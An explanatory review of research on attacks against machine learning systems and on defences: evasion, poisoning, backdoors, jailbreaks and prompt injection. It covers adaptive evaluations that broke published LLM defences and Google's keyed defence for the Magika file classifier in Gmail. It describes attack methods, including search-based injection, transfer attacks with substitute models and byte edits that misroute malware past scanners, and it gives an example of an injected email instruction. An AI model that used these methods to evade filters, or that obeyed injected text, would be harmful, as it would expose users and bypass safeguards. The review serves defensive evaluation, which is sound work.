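# Real-world testing and usability of defences against attacks on machine learning systems

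## What are the attacks and defences, and what counts as a real-world test?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes more from examples than from rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for instance, learns patterns from a large collection of messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and uses those patterns to sort new mail. Learning from examples gives attackers two openings that ordinary programs lack. They can craft an input that the finished model gets wrong, or tamper with the examples it learns from.

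Researchers had shown by 2004 that crafted messages could fool spam filters, and the first known tampering with training data followed in 2006. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that the field produced over 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the latest final edition of the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains as a common vocabulary. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November that concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

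### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

In an evasion attack, someone alters or writes an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly. Such an input is called an adversarial example. In one well-known experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and an image classifier misread signs that a human driver would still recognise. The usual attack on images uses the scores that a classifier computes for each possible label from the pixel values. An attacker who can see the model's workings calculates which slight change to the pixels most raises the score of a wrong label, then repeats this step, keeping the total change small, until the classifier's answer changes. Attackers have less freedom to alter other kinds of data, because altered malware still has to run and an altered sentence still has to carry its meaning.

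In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data, or with updates sent to a model during training, to change what the model learns. In an early demonstration on spam filters, researchers wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail. Once a filter had trained on those messages, it treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block mail that its owner wanted. Broad damage like this usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, but poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs is much harder to notice.

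A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers built the first one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and relabelling those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, a good score on ordinary test images is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

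Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. They list only a few documented cases. One is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day after users had corrupted it. The others involved Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware. All these systems kept learning from material that outsiders could submit.

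Language models, the systems behind chatbots, face two attacks with names of their own. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a language model to give what its safeguards should refuse, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material a language model reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. A person might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain a line telling the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger. The attack can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as one stretch of text, with no reliable mark of which is which. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in prompt injection the user is usually the victim. (Vassilev and colleagues call the email case *indirect* prompt injection, and keep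 *direct* prompt injection for cases where the user is the attacker.)

Both are evasion attacks on language models. The attacker does not interfere with training and does all the harm through a specially written input to the trained model. The NIST taxonomy lists them under separate headings for generative AI, but its glossary defines an adversarial example as an input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior", which covers them, and some automated jailbreaks derive directly from older attacks on text classifiers. Grouping them with other evasion attacks is useful because a test of defences, whether for a malware detector or a chatbot, means little unless readers know whether the attacker had a chance to adapt the input to those defences.

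### Five families of defence

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on adversarial examples paired with the correct answers. The developer repeatedly generates new examples against the current model and trains on them. Training on stronger attacks produces a more resistant model. The method takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model to refuse known jailbreaks.

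Detectors and filters are separate programs that examine the main model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks like an attack, without changing the model itself. In chatbots and agents, the detector is often a second language model. An attacker can try to fool the detector too, and it may be fooled by the same inputs as the model it protects. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr has also shown, in theoretical work, that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

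A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no change to an input below a stated size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. The larger that answer's lead over the others, the larger the change the guarantee covers. For some inputs, the lead is too small to guarantee anything.

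Voting also works against poisoning. The developer splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so that a poisoned example can affect only one vote. If 70 of 100 such models choose one label and 30 choose another, an attacker with fewer than 20 poisoned examples cannot change the result. All these guarantees are narrow. For example, a proof that covers small changes in pixel values does not cover a reworded email.

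Data cleaning removes suspicious training examples before the model learns from them. One early method trains the model with and without an example and discards the example if including it lowers accuracy. Later methods look for outliers. Cleaning works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data, and it may miss a small, careful poisoning. A simpler precaution is to check that the data are what the publisher released. The publisher posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, and whoever downloads the file checks that their copy matches it. Some developers also inspect the finished model for backdoors, though most inspection methods assume a trigger with a fixed pattern.

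The last family of defences limits the system around the model. The designer assumes that some attacks will succeed and restricts what they can achieve. For example, an agent that reads untrusted web pages might have no permission to send email, or one model might read the pages while another, with no direct exposure to them, holds the permissions. Query caps, activity logging and bans on abusive accounts also belong to this family. These measures do not make the model harder to fool, but Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications this way, on the ground that no current defence against prompt injection gives full protection.

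They are similarly reserved about defences in general. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. Most defences are therefore empirical. Developers adopt them because they seem to work, and later attacks have broken many. Some theoretical results point to permanent limits. According to one, if a language model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will bring the behaviour out. In June NIST (2026) announced a further proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously.

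Vassilev and colleagues still see value in testing, because it can close off many routes of attack and raise the effort required above what most attackers are willing or able to put in. On that view, a defence can be worth having even if someone could break it. Its value depends on who the attackers are, how hard they try and how much the defence burdens everyone else. A laboratory test captures only some of these facts about a particular product in use.

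### What the attacker knows, and how testers keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but white-box tests are useful as a worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can avoid most of these queries with a transfer attack, which is built on one model and then used against another that the attacker cannot inspect. Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. When a company publishes its model's parameters, attackers can therefore use that model to develop attacks on other companies' closed models.

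What the attacker knows about the defence matters as much. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces, whereas a static test uses a fixed set of attacks made without knowledge of that defence.

Testers mostly report three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence flags or blocks.

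Each of these figures can mislead without context. Suppose a defence holds the attack success rate to 1% per attempt. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the figure means little without the number of attempts allowed. Similarly, a false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing how rare attacks are. Suppose a mail service handles a million messages a day, including 1,000 attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It will block 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages, so about 91% of the blocked mail is legitimate. A benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages would not reveal this problem.

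### Five levels of evidence

Tests of defences differ in how close they come to real use, and five levels cover most of what researchers and companies do.

1. A static test on a benchmark. The tester runs the defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. This is cheap and easy to repeat, and a defence that fails here is probably not worth pursuing. Success shows only that the defence stops attacks whose makers had never seen it. Comparing defences is difficult even at this level: Vassilev and colleagues complain that published results are routinely incomparable, because papers start from different assumptions and methods.

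2. A test against adaptive attacks in the laboratory. People who know the defence try to break it. A successful attack settles that the defence can fail under the conditions of the test, and the effort involved gives some idea of how high the barrier is. Survival is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. The test cannot show how the defence treats a product's ordinary users, or whether real attackers would go to the same trouble.

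3. A replay of real data or a shadow deployment. The operator runs the defence on recorded traffic, or on live traffic while recording its decisions without acting on them. This gives a realistic false positive rate and shows whether the defence is fast enough. It cannot show how people respond, because nobody experiences the decisions. The figures also depend on knowing which inputs really were attacks, and an attack that nobody noticed at the time goes into the record as harmless.

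4. Live deployment with side effects measured. The defence now blocks things, and the operator counts wrongly blocked users, complaints, delays and computing bills. This shows whether a business can live with the defence. It does not show that the defence stops attacks, since a quiet month may simply be one in which nobody attacked.

5. A measured effect on real attackers. The operator compares what attackers achieve with the defence and without it, for instance in accounts taken over or money stolen. Only this level shows directly that a defence reduces harm. It needs a fair comparison, because the number of attacks rises and falls for many other reasons. The result may not last once attackers adjust, and some of them may just have moved to an easier target.

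Higher levels are closer to real use, but they do not necessarily involve stronger attackers. A filter in live service may have faced only crude attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake sites built to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without any of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. Handling such pages well is a real achievement at level 4 or 5, but a specialist at level 2 might still defeat the same defence quickly. A defence tuned against optimised attacks, in turn, may never have been tested on simple edits such as a cropped logo.

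In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission. The target may be a finished product, but the attackers are testers, whose budget and motives may differ from those of real attackers. Red-teaming counts as level 2 if the testers adapt to the defence and as level 1 if they only run through a list of known attacks.

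## Do published defences hold up when the attacker adapts to them?

Skilled testers have broken most of the published defences they have attacked adaptively, often after those defences had near-perfect scores in static tests. This happened first with image classifiers and then with language models. Some defences have held up better, mainly those that limit what a system can do, but they have faced fewer and weaker tests.

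### Why static tests overstate a defence

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, which developers can study and often train on. A good score may therefore show only that the defence recognises familiar examples, while a real attacker can try different attacks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt a classifier of handwritten digits whose designers had trained it to put adversarial images in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of attacks made against an unprotected version. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack method at the protected classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average.

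In an adaptive evaluation, the tester proposes an attack, runs it against the defended system, scores how close it came to succeeding, revises the most promising attempts and tries again. With image classifiers, the tester uses the pixel calculation described earlier, with a score that usually combines fooling the classifier and escaping the detector. Choosing that score takes much of the skill, because a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. This calculation is less reliable on language models because words cannot change by tiny amounts, so testers usually have another language model or people write and revise the attacks.

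Researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know how a defence works and for attackers who keep revising their attacks based on the results. The strongest tests include both, but a test may include only one, so *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives them separate names.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers, including the handwritten-digit detector, and defeated all ten. Against an attacker who knew the method, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

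A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences spoiled the gradient, the signal an attacker follows when adjusting pixels, for instance by adding random steps or steps with no usable gradient. This stops the standard attack but doesn't remove the classifier's mistakes, so an attacker who finds another method can still exploit them. Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing signal and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The remaining two used adversarial training. The stronger one still classified 47% of a set of small colour photographs correctly under attack, and its developers' claims stood.

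Developers responded by testing more of their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share tested this way rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked 13 recent defences from top conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and defeated all of them. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence instead of working out how to attack their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own, but no single attack would have worked on all 13. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, which limits what the automated tools now offered to engineering teams can prove.

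Given this history, a claim to have tested a defence against adaptive attacks is weak evidence on its own. Image classifiers have also been left with few good defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Certified defences keep their guarantees, but typically only for changes too small to see.

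### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models went back to weaker tests. In the view of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Most developers ran a fixed list of old jailbreaks or injections, or a general-purpose attack program on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to work. They used four kinds of attacker:

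- A gradient method, which estimates which changes of wording would help most. They found it unreliable on language models and used it against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns by trial and error. It saw the defended system's replies, made five attempts per session and ran 32 sessions for each target.
- A search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. Each scenario allowed up to 800 queries.
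- People. More than 500 took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent act on each attempt, but nobody told them which defence, if any, was in place.

The attack success rate was above 90% against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

| Defence | How it works | Result of automated adaptive attack |
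|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to favour it | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned on known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
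| Protect AI Detector | Screens text with a separate classifier | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with Google's commercial filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

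These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each one using the test from its original paper, and those tests differ. They ran the four screening tools with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew the full design. The search still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker lacked that knowledge.

The gap between fixed attacks and the search attack was widest for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues tested both defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent handles everyday jobs such as email and travel bookings. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded over 95%.

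Their detailed results suggest that the defence contributed little even to the 1% figure. That figure came from adding Spotlighting to a model that its developers had already trained against injection. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack worked on that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attack worked 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without. GPT-5 Mini blocked every fixed attack with no added defence, yet the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A low success rate for fixed attacks can therefore reflect the underlying model rather than the added defence, and it does not predict how well that model will resist a persistent attacker.

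GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than the other models. The attack success rate against it was 47% with Spotlighting and 69% with prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test this.

The human attackers succeeded most often. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

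Other work also finds that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, though by a smaller margin. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static and adaptive attacks on a range of defences for one small model. The average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Google has also run adaptive tests on its own Gemini models.

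Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks would have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. They add that such defences suit only some tasks. These defences limit the system around the model, and the few adaptive tests of this kind of defence are encouraging. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one hand-written attack, so a stronger attacker might still get past Progent.

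*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which an automated attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not extend far, because keeping particular secrets out of replies is a much narrower task than keeping an agent from doing harm.

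### Has a defence failed if it only raises the attacker's cost?

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker has ample computing power, as is standard in computer security, because they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Cryptography also relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation, but the amount required is beyond any existing technology. In their view, a defence that an attacker can break in a day with a cluster of ordinary processors does not offer that kind of security.

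Real attackers, however, have limited budgets, which is partly why Vassilev and colleagues value even defences that someone could break. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers. A defence that only raises an attacker's costs has not failed if the increase is large compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Judging this requires measuring the increase, but most papers on defences report only a success rate.

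The number of queries the search attack needs is a rough measure of how much work a defence adds for the attacker. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the median successful search needed 13 queries. With either Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching it needed 14, so these two defences added almost no work. PIGuard raised the median to 46, not counting the 29% of scenarios in which the search never succeeded. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. The generous query budget mattered less than it might seem, because most of the successful attacks needed a few dozen queries, which almost anyone could run.

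Results from the human competition are more mixed. On one task, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, so a successful attack took much more effort. On another, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Each comparison covers only one task, and participants varied widely in skill, so these figures are imprecise.

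Query counts can also understate the difficulty of a real attack. The search received the detectors' confidence scores, which someone who plants an injection in a stranger's email would not normally see, and that attacker might get only one try. But anyone who can buy the same product can test the attack on their own account first, unless the seller notices and closes the account.

Several groups have proposed ways to report the resources an attack requires. The simplest, in *TRACE* (2026), divides the average effort spent on each target by the success rate, then compares the result with that for the undefended model. If an attacker makes 100 queries per target and a defence cuts the success rate from 50% to 10%, the average number of queries per success rises fivefold, from 200 to 1,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak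 that works across a whole category of harmful requests. This is a better guide where attackers can reuse what they find, because they pay once for a jailbreak they can use many times. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) presents risk as a function of the attacker's computing power, so readers can look up the risk at the budget they are worried about.

An attacker's success rate can rise steeply with repeated attempts, which a single figure doesn't show. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, under adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

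### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

Adversarial training of a language model often starts from a collection of attacks that work. He and colleagues, of the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, report a case from November 2026 in which a bigger collection did not make the defence stronger.

He et al. ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection of injections, rewarding it when it finished the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using one fixed attack and two that kept revising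 their injections. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, calculates from the published percentages that in the worst of the three tests, the attacker hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

With a sample this small, a gap of at least eight tasks would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two copies were equally robust (treating the results as independent samples). He and colleagues repeated the comparison in three other setups, with a different model, a different training method or both. The larger collection did worse in two and better in one, each time by only one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. He and colleagues chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates do not show how often attacks would succeed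 on ordinary tasks. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always help, but it does not establish that they do harm.

He and colleagues suspect that the larger collection consisted largely of the same few tricks in different words. Both programs are rewarded for success, so repeating a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, keeps earning rewards. Both also include a mechanism to encourage variety, but it acts on wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that their program satisfied it by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise notes that most earlier attack programs for prompt injection optimise for success and efficiency but not explicitly for variety.

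To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack, and reduced the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another language model then scored how well those techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. The score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's score stopped improving after about 50 of its 250 training steps. These results fit their explanation, but nobody has compared the scoring model's ratings with human judgements. He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

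Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack program an extra reward when a successful injection uses a technique new to the collection. On Qwen3-4B it gathered 8,299 attacks, the largest collection of the three, and the same reinforcement learning then cut the worst result to 8 tasks in 40. A large collection can evidently help if it is varied. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the material it has read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

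With both parts in place, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on each of two small models. Attackers who kept revising their attempts succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 hard tasks across three models. On the most vulnerable of the three, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger attack's success rate fell from 92.5% before the training to 10% afterwards. The trained agents could still do ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 65% of them, up from 62% before the training.

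These are good results against a fairly weak attacker. A small model wrote the attacks, with about 250 attempts per task. It used feedback from failed attempts, but nobody adjusted the attacks to exploit PIPETTE's design. Results for an older defence, MetaSecAlign, suggest that a stronger attacker could do much better. One of He and colleagues' two attacks, which uses the search method of Nasr and colleagues, succeeded in 12.5% of tasks against a small model with MetaSecAlign training. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a larger model with the same kind of training, using a far more capable model to write the attacks and up to 800 queries. The models and tasks differed too, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole gap. But PIPETTE has not been tested against an attacker like theirs, so its 0% to 10% does not show that it would do better than MetaSecAlign did.

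### What a buyer can infer from a robustness figure

A near-zero attack success rate in a static test may be due more to the underlying model than to the defence, so a buyer should ask for the same test with the defence switched off. If the rate barely changes, the test gives no reason to pay for the defence.

An adaptive test is more informative, but the attack success rate it measures is a minimum, because attackers with the same access can do at least as well as the testers, and more skilled or patient ones may do much better. Results from small tests are also uncertain. A defence that withstands attack on all 40 tasks in a test could still fail on about 7% of tasks of that kind.

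Two vendors' figures are comparable only if they come from tests with the same underlying model, tasks, attacker and number of attempts. The number of attacks a vendor has collected or blocked can't replace such a comparison. As Zorz suggests, a buyer who hears that a product faced thousands of successful attacks might ask how many were really the same attack.

A reported attack success rate of 0% may mean that the attack was not working at all. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection that its developers tested on fixed attacks and then against PISmith, an adaptive attacker. In most configurations PISmith never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The developers left the runs out of their results rather than present them as perfect robustness, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A buyer can ask whether the same attack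 breaks the undefended model, and what the testers changed when it failed against the defended one.

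## Which defences have been tested inside email and malware filters?

Google and Microsoft have put three defences against evasion attacks into their email and malware filters and published figures on them. Google changed a file classifier in Gmail in 2025, Microsoft began adding specially constrained models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, and Google had rebuilt part of Gmail's spam filter by 2023. The file classifier's defence has faced the most determined attacks, but only in the laboratory. The figures for the two older defences come from real users, but the companies measured their own products. Nobody has published a fair comparison of attackers' success with and without any of these defences in place.

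### How a misrouted attachment could get past Gmail

Gmail handles too many attachments to run every malware scanner on each one. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, explain that Gmail first runs a quick check comparing the file with known malware. If nothing matches, another program identifies the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs.

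Magika is a neural network for identifying file types that Google released to the public in 2024. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and picks the most likely of 113 file types (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024). This takes about 6 milliseconds on a single processor. Gmail and Google Drive use it on hundreds of billions of files a week.

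Magika only identifies file types, but its mistakes can still let malware through. If it misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't built to detect PDF malware. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which is the hard part. Magika's developers had warned that they had not designed it to resist attacks, but Gmail adopted it because it recognised many important file types better than the existing tools did.

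Gmail also ran the same version of Magika that Google had published, so anyone could download the parameters and prepare a white-box attack. Nasr and Fratantonio's team, which included seven of Magika's developers, did this with a gradient method that team members Nasr and Nicholas Carlini had helped devise for jailbreaking language models. When the team could alter any byte, changing five made Magika misclassify 90% of files. Many such changes would break the file, so the team then altered only parts that programs ignore, such as comments. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes evaded Magika in 90% of cases across seven common formats, and larger changes worked on every file.

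These percentages measure how often files were misrouted, not how often malware was missed. The files came from Magika's test set, and its developers had excluded any file from the VirusTotal service that an antivirus engine flagged. To test Gmail's whole process, the team sent one malicious PDF to their own account, with Gmail's permission, and it arrived.

They had to make two allowances for this proof of concept. They picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so the quick check would not stop it. They also removed the file extension, because Gmail does not rely on Magika alone. Gmail blocks files ending in ".exe" outright, and it appears to send files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classifies them. Without an extension, the file may not open on the recipient's computer, and the recipient may be less inclined to try. The experiment shows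 that the filter could be bypassed, but one delivered file cannot show how often real malware could have done so.

### Five defences that a well-resourced attacker could get round

The team wanted to let Google keep publishing Magika while running a different, private version in Gmail. An attacker would then need a transfer attack, developed on substitute models trained from the public code and similar data. The team assumed the attacker knows everything about the defence except its secrets and random choices. They acted as the attacker and trained their substitutes on data drawn from a collection of 20 million files.

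They first tried the easiest option, which is to retrain the same network from a different random starting point. When an attacker with one substitute changed 10 bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the model itself. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. Such changes are more likely to exploit a mistake that every network of this kind makes. As the number of substitutes grew, the attack became nearly as effective as a direct attack on the hidden model.

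Next they gave the private model a different architecture, varying the number and size of its layers. Attacks built on a single public model transferred less often. The attacker responded by training more substitutes with a variety of architectures, and the success rate rose again. The team thought that a defender with a lot of computing power might still stop some of these attacks.

Secret preprocessing looked more promising. The private model still read 1,536 bytes, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the public ones. An attack built on one substitute model rarely worked on Gmail's, because it might change bytes that Gmail's model never read. However, the number of plausible positions is limited. The attacker could raise the success rate above 90% by training up to 4,096 substitutes, each with randomly chosen positions. An attacker could be more efficient by first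 sending test files and using their classifications to narrow down the positions. Magika has only about one megabyte of parameters, so a well-funded group could afford to train many copies.

None of these measures reduced accuracy on ordinary files much, but adversarial training did. The team trained private models on files in which an attack had changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% without this training to 97% at 10 bytes and below 90% at 15. When the attacker changed more bytes than the model had seen in training, nearly every attack still succeeded.

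Even the smaller loss, two percentage points, would mean billions more misclassified files a week if it carried over to the mix of files that Gmail and Drive handle. An attacker could also train the substitutes the same way, so the team did not pursue the method further.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found a related weakness in laboratory tests of other malware detectors, which developers keep updating as malware changes. Training the detectors against a white-box gradient attack called PGD protected them from PGD, and training them against a different attack, MalGuise, reduced MalGuise's success. But MalGuise training gave no protection against PGD, and PGD training did not reliably help against MalGuise. A vendor who uses adversarial training therefore has to predict correctly which attacks its detector will face.

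The fifth defence, similarity unpairing, alters the public model and leaves the private one alone. Transfer attacks exploit mistakes that two models share, so the developer trains the public model to respond differently to the same changes. During this training, the developer minimises

*classification error + λ × similarity*

where the similarity term compares the gradients of the two models, and λ sets how much weight it gets. The public model stays accurate, but its gradients no longer point to changes that work on the private one. This helped against an attacker who used only the public model. An attacker who trained further substitutes with the same method needed to change far fewer bytes, and the advantage largely disappeared.

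### The keyed defence that Google deployed

Secret positions had failed because an attacker could try enough of them. The team therefore looked for a preprocessing method with too many possible settings to try, and chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in 16-byte blocks using a secret key, normally for at least ten rounds. The new defence applies just one round to Magika's 1,536 bytes before passing them to the network, which is trained to classify files from scrambled bytes.

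The network can still do this because a given key always scrambles the same 16 bytes in the same way. If PDFs tend to begin with a certain sequence, their scrambled versions will also tend to begin with a certain sequence, which the network can learn instead. An attacker without the key cannot work out how changing a byte will alter the network's input. Training substitutes with other keys helps the attacker little, since each learns from differently scrambled data.

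More scrambling would have hidden more but left the network fewer patterns to learn. Accuracy dropped significantly as the number of rounds increased, and it also dropped when the team used a mode of AES in which the scrambling of each block depends on the block before. A single round would be far too weak to keep a message secret, but it can work here because the attacker never sees the scrambled bytes, only what Gmail does with the file.

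The team tested the defence against an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with different keys and random starting points. The attack succeeded 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, which is negligible compared with the milliseconds Magika already takes. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

The original attacker, who reached 90% with 13 bytes, had the model's parameters. The attacker in this test, who reached 20%, did not, so part of the improvement comes from keeping the model private. A fairer comparison is with the other private models. Attackers who trained enough substitutes could reach success rates of about 90% against those, so the keyed version is still much better.

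The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody inspects malware by eye, so the changes need not be small, and in most common binary formats an attacker can alter more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without breaking the file. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the defended model can still fail when someone changes a large number of bytes at random. The defence would not stop an attacker who obtained the key and parameters, or one who could try a very large number of variants on Gmail itself, although Google might notice the second kind of attack. The researchers claim only that having the public version of Magika no longer helps an attacker fool the private one.

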